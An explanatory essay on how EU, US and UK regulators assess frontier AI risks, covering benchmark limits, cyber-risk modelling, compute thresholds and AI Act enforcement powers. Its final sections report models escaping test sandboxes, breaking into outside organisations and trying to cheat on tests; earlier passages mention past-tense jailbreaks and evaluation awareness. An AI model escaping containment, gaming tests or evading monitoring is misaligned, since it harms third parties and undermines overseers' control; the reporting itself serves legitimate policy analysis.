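# How regulators assess AI risks they cannot yet measure

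## Why a test score is not a measure of risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A single model can write software, answer medical questions, plan a laboratory procedure and operate a computer on a user's behalf. Governments in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom now expect regulators to judge how dangerous these models are, and much of the regulators' evidence consists of test results. These results come from developers, public evaluators (government bodies that test models themselves) and independent verifiers (organisations outside both government and the developer).

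Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, uses this definition, as do international safety standards. Assessing a risk therefore requires estimating how often the harm will happen and how bad it will be, and no test of an AI model provides either estimate directly.

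Most tests fall into two groups. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a program. A safeguard test checks whether protections, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and filters on its inputs and outputs, stop people from misusing it. A regulator needs both, because a very capable model with strong protections may be less dangerous than a mediocre one that anybody can download and alter. Both kinds of test also depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time.

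Hacking exercises usually follow a format called capture the flag, in which the contestant receives a deliberately flawed program or website and has to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Cybench, a widely used benchmark, consists of 40 such tasks and uses the fastest human team's solving time as a measure of difficulty. If a new model solved nearly all of them, its score would not measure how much more dangerous the world had become.

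### From the score to the harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to answer that question with numbers. They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states, and in each one estimated harm as a product of four factors:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

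In an invented example, if 100 gangs each try 20 times a year, succeed one time in twenty and cause $200,000 of damage per success, the expected harm is $20 million a year. If an AI model raised each of these four factors by half, the total would rise about fivefold. The Cybench score affects this total only through somebody's judgement of how far a model with that score would shift each factor. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general procedure: estimate the harm with little or no use of AI, ask experts how each factor changes as models reach higher benchmark scores, then combine the answers by repeated random sampling so that the total reflects the experts' uncertainty.

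A test score can understate what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a capability evaluation can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. They grant that regulators may not need an upper bound for misuse by people, since it would be enough for testers to be better than attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. That is plausible when the attackers are amateurs, but when they are a state's intelligence service, a regulator would have to know how good that service is, which is secret. A score can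 also be too high if the test questions were in the model's training data, or lose its meaning if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

Regulators worry about a model's ability to break into a real organisation, and even an accurate score on capture-the-flag tasks is only a loose proxy for that ability. Bengio and colleagues cite an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level contest in 2025 but solved nothing in a professional one. Models have improved a great deal since, but the tests are still a loose proxy because most cover isolated skills, and some give the model a program's source code, which a real attacker often lacks.

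The isolation matters because an attack is a sequence of steps. Murray and colleagues describe it with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics, and assume that the attacker must succeed at every tactic a scenario includes. The chance of overall success is then the product of the chances at each step. If an attack has ten steps and the attacker has an 80% chance of succeeding at each, the whole attack succeeds about 11% of the time. A model that makes one step certain raises this only to 13%, while a model that raises every step to 90% brings it to 35%. A regulator cannot tell from a high score on one step which kind of model it is dealing with. Some steps also had no suitable test. For tricking employees into giving up access, for example, Murray and colleagues had to extrapolate from the hacking scores.

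Risk also depends on who would use the ability. A model may help a skilled gang work faster and let a novice carry out an attack that was previously out of reach. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effects for one scenario, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until payment) aimed at small and medium-sized firms. The experts differed far more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over the chances of success, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Part of the difference may arise because a probability cannot exceed one, while a head count has no such limit. Even so, the estimates are weakest for the most capable models, which regulators most need to judge. Records of real attacks are of limited help. According to Bengio and colleagues, criminal and state-linked groups do use AI in their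 operations, but a rise in recorded attacks could also reflect better detection or other causes.

The calculation in *Toward Quantitative Modeling* greatly simplifies the role of protections. It assumes that attackers can use all of the model's dangerous abilities, because they have either bypassed the safeguards or altered a model whose weights (its learned parameters) are public. It therefore estimates risk with the safeguards removed. To correct the estimate, a regulator would need to know what share of determined users the safeguards stop, and for how long. Safeguard tests give a partial answer at best. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers got past some models' training against harmful requests by putting the request in the past tense. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that many protections are too new to have a record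 in real use. Victims also have defences. A company that keeps offline backups loses less to ransomware, and its security staff may use the same AI model to find and repair a flaw before an attacker finds it.

The remaining factor is damage, which Murray and colleagues count in dollars. This gives all nine scenarios a common unit but fits poorly where an attack on critical infrastructure could kill people. In seven of the nine, the estimated yearly harm was higher with the AI models of late 2025 than without AI. The size of the increase depended heavily on who made the estimates. When the team compared human experts with AI-simulated ones on the ransomware scenario, the increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. A regulator could hardly defend a fine or a ban with a figure that can change tenfold when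 different experts make the estimate. The exercise is more useful for identifying what to find out, because each expert has to say which factor they think AI will change and by how much.

### Fields where regulators can count failures

Older safety-critical industries set their limits in terms of risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. They also cite the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Engineers calculate an aircraft's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts, rather than by testing it for a billion hours, and accident investigators correct the figure over decades of flying.

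Medicines regulators judge a named substance, at a stated dose, for a stated illness, after trials that compare patients who took it with patients who did not. The closest equivalent in AI is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with a model and without it, for instance with only an internet search. Bengio and colleagues describe the early uplift studies on biological weapons as small, quickly outdated, and possibly unrepresentative in their choice of participants. A realistic trial of whether a model helps people make weapons could also break national security law or an international treaty, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks such as growing low-risk bacteria, which adds another proxy to the measurement.

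AI has no comparable accident record. Public databases of AI incidents exist, but many depend on voluntary reports, so they may show which incidents drew attention rather than which were most frequent or most severe. An AI product can also change after it is assessed. Conformity assessment, the procedure by which a manufacturer shows before sale that a product meets legal requirements, works best when the product then stays the same. But a developer can update a model after release, a customer can connect it to new tools, and either can improve its answers by letting it compute for longer. So the model that failed half the hacking exercise in March may pass it in June without any new training.

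A measure of risk also needs units for the likelihood and amount of harm. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these frameworks mostly set limits as capability thresholds, which require certain protections once a model can do a certain thing. These thresholds don't specify how likely or how large the harm would be. Many developers also report marginal risk, the increase over some baseline, but they choose different baselines, such as human performance, their own previous model, or a competitor's model. If each company compares its new model with the last one on the market, every increase can look small while the total risk keeps growing. Legislators have sometimes used a compute threshold instead, a legal line at a given number of arithmetic operations used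 in training. Compute is easier to measure than capability, but it is a less direct indicator of harm.

### The evaluation gap and the evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release test results to predict reliably how useful or risky a model will be in practice. For a regulator, this means that a test result can fall short of what the decision requires. They trace the gap partly to tests that do not measure what they are meant to, such as multiple-choice questions that a model can answer by shortcuts, and partly to the many uses that testers cannot foresee. A third cause is that a model can score well and still behave badly. In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical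 advice, while their benchmark scores hardly changed.

Test scores can overstate or understate what a model will do in practice. They often overstate how useful it will be at work, because real jobs are messier than test tasks. They can understate danger, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo, when attackers have better tools or more patience than the testers. A regulator therefore cannot correct the scores by applying a standard discount.

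This leaves governments with what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early, on thin evidence, may entrench rules that do not work or that do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious damage. Developers faced a version of this dilemma in 2025. One study found that an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, but evidence on whether such models would help a novice build a weapon was mixed. Several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that possibility.

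The case for acting early is stronger for measures that are easy to reverse. A company can remove an unnecessary filter in a week, whereas a mistaken statute may take years to amend. Waiting for a careful study of one model also has limited value, because by the time the study is complete, the developer may be selling a more capable model.

### Three reasons a problem stays open

Whether more research would help depends on why a problem is unsolved. Ziosi and colleagues sorted the open problems at each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, by cause. Some persist because there is no scientific or technical consensus, for example on how to design capability evaluations that stay valid as models improve. Others come from a conflict with established risk management, for example when developers set limits on a model's capabilities where safety engineers would set them on harm.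 The rest involve settled principles that are poorly implemented. For example, standards already tell organisations to consider foreseeable misuse, but most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

The sorting is open to argument. Ziosi and colleagues class the lack of comparable risk measures, including the competing baselines, as an implementation problem, although developers disagree about which baseline is right. The distinction is still useful to a regulator, as the model that passed the hacking exercise shows. Nobody has an agreed method for converting its score into a chance of completing a real attack, and a regulator cannot get one by issuing a legal order. The developer's policy is based on the score rather than on expected damage, but standards bodies and regulators could change that by writing different criteria. If the developer holds records of how customers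 use the model for hacking but does not share them, a regulator with the power to demand them could get them without any scientific advance.

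## The frameworks regulators inherited

A regulator who obtains a developer's records still needs a legal procedure for judging them, and most existing procedures are older than frontier models. EU officials work from product safety law. American agencies have reviewed medical devices for decades, and since 2011 they have had common guidance on banks' statistical models. The compute threshold is newer, but when the US government first adopted one in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. Each of these tools rests on an assumption about the product that is false for frontier models.

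### Product safety and the intended purpose

EU product law regulates lifts, toys and pacemakers in much the same way. Legislators set broad safety requirements, standards committees turn them into detailed technical standards, and manufacturers show that their products comply before selling them. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends this method to AI systems it classifies as high-risk.

The procedure begins with the intended purpose, the use for which the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) designed it. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside assessment, such as a lift, or because its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. Both routes depend heavily on the provider's own statement of purpose. EU legislators confirmed this for safety components when they amended the Act through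 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, an AI system has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only assists users or adds convenience does not qualify, even inside a regulated product.

The provider can work out what to test from the system's stated purpose. A company that sells software for ranking job applications knows whom the system affects, what counts as an error and which groups of applicants to compare. The legal requirements for such a system cover bias, accuracy, resistance to attack and transparency, but only in general terms. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, supply the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a company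 that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat its product as lawful until somebody shows otherwise.

Conformity assessment comes last. For some products, a notified body, which is a testing organisation designated by a national authority, examines the evidence, but in many other cases the provider examines its own. According to the recitals to the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system inside a product does not automatically require a notified body if the law on that product lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead. Among the listed sensitive uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require one. The assessment also applies to a particular design. Under the transitional rules, a system already on sale can stay on sale without an assessment until its design changes significantly, at which point the provider must comply in full.

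None of these high-risk obligations applies yet. Legislators moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The European Union's main stated reasons were that the standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Work on the standards continues, according to *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, a notice from Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body. The delay shows how much the method depends on standards. Without them, a company would have had to guess what level of accuracy was enough, and an assessor would have had little to check the answer against. The high-risk obligations also deal with the easier cases, because every system they cover has a known purpose.

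A frontier model has no single intended purpose. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many products, a definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. A stated purpose of "general assistance" gives an assessor almost nothing to test and does not restrain a customer who wants to write ransomware.

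The duty to consider foreseeable misuse is a partial remedy. It requires a ladder maker, for example, to allow for people who stand on the top step. But Ziosi and colleagues judge the methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models to be immature, because what a model can do depends on the prompts, tools and software used with it. They add that the main international standards on AI risk, including two from 2023, mostly address systems built for one task.

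EU legislators responded by giving general-purpose models a separate chapter of the Act, which began to apply in August 2025 and which the Omnibus did not postpone. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the chapter, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity. The makers of the most capable models therefore have less legal certainty than a manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard.

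The Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban covers systems intended to produce such images, and any system from which they are a foreseeable and reproducible result if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. EU law can therefore hold a provider responsible for uses it never intended. The rule is workable because the harm is specific and an authorised tester can check whether the system produces it, but nobody can check in the same way whether a model would help someone shut down a power grid.

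### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also reviews medical devices against an intended use, through three main routes. Under 510(k), the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. De Novo is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for high-risk devices. For example, the manufacturer of software that marks possible tumours on chest scans can compare the software's marks with diagnoses that doctors have confirmed.

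Software that analyzes medical scans can improve as the manufacturer collects more of them, but a significant change normally requires a new submission. The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, explained in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The manufacturer describes the modifications it expects to make, sets out how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new submission for each one.

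Suppose the tumour software works with scanners from three makers and the company wants to add a fourth. Its plan might require the company to retrain the software on 5,000 scans from the new machine and test it on 1,000 others. The updated software might also have to find at least 92% of the confirmed tumours without raising more false alarms than before. If it finds only 90%, the company cannot release it under the plan. The plan would not cover an update to detect heart disease as well, because that is a new intended use.

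The FDA first finalised this guidance in December 2024. *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (Ropes & Gray, 2024) singled out devices designed to evolve over time as likely to benefit most. The current version, dated August 2025, covers all three review routes and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

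This is the most promising of the inherited tools for a product that keeps changing, because it addresses the weakness of a one-time assessment. However, it works only if the manufacturer can specify the change and the pass mark in advance. A frontier developer can plan to train its next model on more data with more computing power, but it cannot list everything the model will be able to do, and the dangerous abilities may be ones nobody set out to produce.

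Part of the idea could still apply. A developer might agree in advance that it can replace a misuse filter whenever the new one blocks at least as many of an agreed set of attacks as the old one. A newly trained model would always need a fresh review. Even this would be harder than in medicine because attackers, unlike tumours, change their methods to get past the software, so the agreed set of attacks would need constant replacement.

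### Bank models and known outcomes

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, to detect fraud and to estimate how much capital they need. A faulty model can lose a bank a lot of money before anyone notices. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing this risk. Together with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, they replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new guidance takes its name from the Federal Reserve letter that introduced it, *SR 26-2* (2026).

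The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It also outlines good practice, in which a bank develops and tests each model for a particular use. Validators then examine the model's conceptual soundness, or whether its theory, data and assumptions make sense for that use. They also carry out outcomes analysis, comparing the model's estimates with what happened. Afterwards, the bank monitors the model and keeps clear lines of responsibility for it, including when it bought the model from a vendor.

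Outcomes analysis gives the process its strength. If a credit model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year and 350 do, validators know the model is wrong and by how much. They can then look for the cause, because the model has a limited number of inputs, such as income and existing debt, and someone has written down how it combines them.

Frontier models don't fit this procedure well. They usually produce text, code or actions, which reviewers can't check against recorded outcomes the way they can check a predicted default rate. Reviewers also have little to examine when they assess conceptual soundness, because nobody has written down how a model's billions of learned parameters combine to produce an answer.

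For the most serious harms, there may be no outcomes to analyse. If one model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe and another has a 0.01% chance, the probability of five years without a catastrophe is about 95% for the first and 99.95% for the second. A supervisor who observed five such years would learn almost nothing about which model was in use, although the first is a hundred times as dangerous.

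The three agencies' guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies described both as novel and rapidly evolving. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, interprets the exclusion as a sign that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework, not necessarily that banks can leave it ungoverned. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell also notes that banks' general risk management duties still apply to these tools.

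The guidance is influential but not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors will criticise a bank only if poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law, not merely for departing from the guidance.

In November 2026 the OCC (2026) filled part of the gap with a framework that guides its bank examiners but sets no requirements for banks. It covers AI in general, which the agency now calls "Super Intelligence" following a recent presidential order, but is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. The first component is a defined purpose and permitted use. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what a system is for and not for, which data it can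 reach, which actions it can take and when a person has to review them. The framework also suggests adapting validation to systems that give different answers to the same question or that a vendor continually updates.

Examiners following this framework would grade a system by the consequences of failure, its power to act and the amount of human oversight, instead of by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is sensible for a bank, which can let its chatbot answer questions about balances but not move money. The developer of the underlying model, however, does not choose how its customers use it. By looking at one user at a time, the OCC in effect gives the model an intended purpose again, and the argument for regulating uses instead of models starts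 from the same approach.

### Compute thresholds

Legislators who wanted to regulate AI models themselves needed a way to identify the most capable ones, and they chose training compute. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. A threshold is a total count of these operations, not a speed.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The developer then has extra duties, including evaluating the model and reducing the risks. At the end of 2024, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* put the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers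 with revenue of about $500 million or more. New York and Illinois have adopted similar definitions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that EU law covers more models and more kinds of risk than any of the American state laws, which mainly require disclosure.

A common approximation for the computing used in training is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

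Parameters are the numbers that the model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of words in its training text. The six comes from counting steps. To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, so the total is two operations plus four. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the result is:

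6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

That is 63% of the EU threshold, so the presumption does not apply, whatever the model can do. If the developer trained the same model on 24 trillion tokens, it would exceed the threshold. The table applies the formula to this model and three other invented ones.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | Above the EU line (10^25)? | Above California's line (10^26)? |
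|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 | No | No |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The formula is less accurate for current models than for those of 2023. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those parameters. Developers also do more training by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the graded results. The formula leaves out the computing needed to produce those attempts.

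### Why compute is losing its value as a measure

Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the thresholds have no strong technical basis. Part of her case concerns distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one. The 8-billion-parameter model in the table used about a fortieth of the computing needed to reach the EU threshold. If its developer trained it on the answers of the largest model in the table, it could gain many of that model's abilities and stay far below both thresholds. New York's legislators originally covered distilled models but removed them in March 2026, when they adopted California's wording. The Commission's guidelines keep some smaller variants within the general-purpose rules if the larger model qualified, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose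 AI models* (2025), but that category is lower than systemic risk.

Better algorithms weaken the measure more gradually. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved each year, a model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train could be matched two years later with 5 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. Cheaper hardware, by contrast, brings more models above the threshold. Maldonado cites projections by Epoch AI, a research group, of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous small models while covering large ones that are no longer near the frontier.

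The computing a model uses to answer questions doesn't count toward its training total. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations to produce a token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 1.4 × 10^14. If the model first reasons through 100,000 tokens, it uses about a hundred times as many. The longer reasoning can improve the answer, but it doesn't change the training total. Two models with the same abilities can therefore fall under different rules if one was trained with more computing and the other relies on longer reasoning when people use it.

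### The defence of compute as a filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept all of this and still prefer them to the alternatives, mainly because developers know early how much compute a model will use. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the recitals of the AI Act assume that developers will know before training ends that a model will exceed the threshold, since training at this scale takes considerable planning. Capability evaluations give their most important results only after the model is trained, when the developer has already spent the money and wants to release the product.

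The figure is also hard to dispute because there is a second way to calculate it. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and uses 40% of their capacity. They perform 4 × 10^18 useful operations per second and reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. A regulator could check a developer's declared total against its chip purchases, electricity use or cloud bills. Regulators have no comparable way to check a claim that a model has been tested thoroughly enough.

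How defensible the threshold is depends on what happens to a model that crosses it. EU legislators used 10^25 operations as a filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, though it would be indefensible as a measure of danger. The developer of a model above the threshold can contest the classification by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it does not present a systemic risk. An unnecessary classification therefore means some paperwork and delay for the developer, but it does not keep the model off the market.

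Maldonado proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would track the danger more closely than a compute threshold, but somebody would have to evaluate a model before its developer knew whether the law applied. With a compute threshold, most developers can do a simple calculation to find out that they are exempt. A capability-based definition makes more sense as a second stage, for models that a simple filter has already picked out or that have drawn attention for other reasons.

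EU law has a version of this second stage. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in that category. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the factors the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computing used, benchmark results and the number of users. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example could therefore still end up in the stricter category.

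The European Commission can also change the threshold. *Article 51* requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient, and allows it to add benchmarks and other indicators. The Commission makes these changes through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted by the original law, so it does not have to reopen the statute. California's law requires only a yearly reassessment of its definition.

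Designation is a better remedy for distillation than a lower threshold. A threshold low enough to catch a strong 8-billion-parameter model would also catch many harmless ones, whereas a designation applies to one model. But before the Commission can designate a small model, it has to know that the model is unusually capable, which it would have to learn largely from capability evaluations.

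## What regulators in the EU, the US and the UK can demand, and with what staff

EU law lets the European Commission demand documents from developers, test a general-purpose model without the developer's consent and, as a last resort, order the developer to take it off the market. American and British officials also test frontier models, but with rare exceptions they need the developer's consent. Regulators with more legal power do not necessarily have more money or staff. The UK's AI Security Institute cannot compel a developer to do anything, yet at the last count it had about twice as many technical staff as the EU unit that does comparable work.

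### From a request for documents to a recall

The AI Office, within the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Its procedure under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act begins with a request for documents and can lead to a recall of the model.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical records that developers must keep of how they trained and tested their models, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office could, for example, ask for the full logs of a hacking exercise, the tools the testers gave the model, and the runs they left out of the published report. It could then judge how hard the testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities.

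Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do so only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk from a model in the strictest category. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access through the model's programming interface, which customers' software uses, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The interface is enough for most capability evaluations, but some methods of drawing out a model's capabilities, such as extra training to remove its refusals, require more access. The article does not mention weights by name, so a developer that wanted to withhold them could argue that the Commission has no right to them.

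Under Article 93, the Commission can "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk only if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", and the evaluation gap leaves that finding open to legal challenge. A high score on a hacking benchmark is a reason for concern, but the developer's lawyers can list the ways the benchmark differs from an attack on a real company. This condition does not apply to a withdrawal. But any measure must be necessary and appropriate, and a court would be unlikely to accept weaker evidence for a recall than for a new filter.

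The AI Office can also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it asks for access or measures. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during these talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This may suit a regulator that cannot measure a risk precisely, because the two sides can agree on a safeguard without agreeing on how large the risk is.

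Outside scientists can prompt the Commission to act. The scientific panel can propose a model for the systemic-risk category, ask the Commission to request information on its behalf, or issue a qualified alert under Article 90 about a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give facts and reasons. It allows the Commission to use its powers but does not oblige it to. The panel is still new, and its second regular meeting, on 23 November 2026, was the first held in person, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

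Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to back these powers with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine for breaching the Act's substantive duties, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model, or failing to carry out a measure. The procedural offences are much easier to prove, because the AI Office can show that a company withheld a test log, for example, without estimating any risk.

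### The first requests and the research exemption

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after fines became available. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office's earlier approach was, in his experience, very cooperative. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties under Article 55, which include reporting serious incidents and keeping the models secure. The office also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on another company's model. These could bring in information that a developer would not volunteer.

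The subjects of the August requests included copyright, cybersecurity and safety, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that the first requests had gone to the makers of the world's most advanced models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these requests covered external evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

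OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 prompted that last question. The company said two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the models had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and were trying to cheat on the test. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations.

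Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The formal requests matter because the office can evaluate compliance only if information gathered under Article 91 has proved insufficient, and documents provided voluntarily do not meet that condition.

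The Commission has since asked both companies for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

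The Commission's power to act on the incidents depends partly on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exempts both incidents, because the models escaped during tests. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Act partly supports each side. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but legislators wrote that limit mainly for planned trials, such as testing recruitment software on real applicants. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world, but not as part of a planned trial. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The reference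 to development would have little effect if the exemption covered everything that happens before release.

The Commission's case may also depend heavily on whether the model was already on the market. One of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If customers could already use a model when it escaped, the developer would have to argue that an internal test run after release still counted as pre-release research. The case is weaker for an unreleased prototype, even though a prototype may be more capable and less well protected.

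The duties of developers of general-purpose AI began in August 2025, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them when OpenAI disclosed its incident in July 2026. A company could also object to a fine for conduct in that period, though it would have no such defence for a misleading answer to a request in October.

Critics want the Commission to move faster. An open letter from three civil society groups, summarised by Uuk, urges EU leaders to follow the requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories, who include two members of the European Parliament, also object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office would need enough qualified staff to do this.

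### The AI Office's staff and contractors

Published figures for the office's size range from 36 to more than 140 because the smaller ones count only one unit. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the whole office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people in late July 2026. These two smaller figures probably describe the same unit, counted at different times or by different rules. Either way, fewer than a third of the staff deal with the safety of the most capable models. The others work on areas such as the rest of the AI Act and support for European AI companies.

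Most members of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also helps the Commission. Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, before the Commission had the power to demand it.

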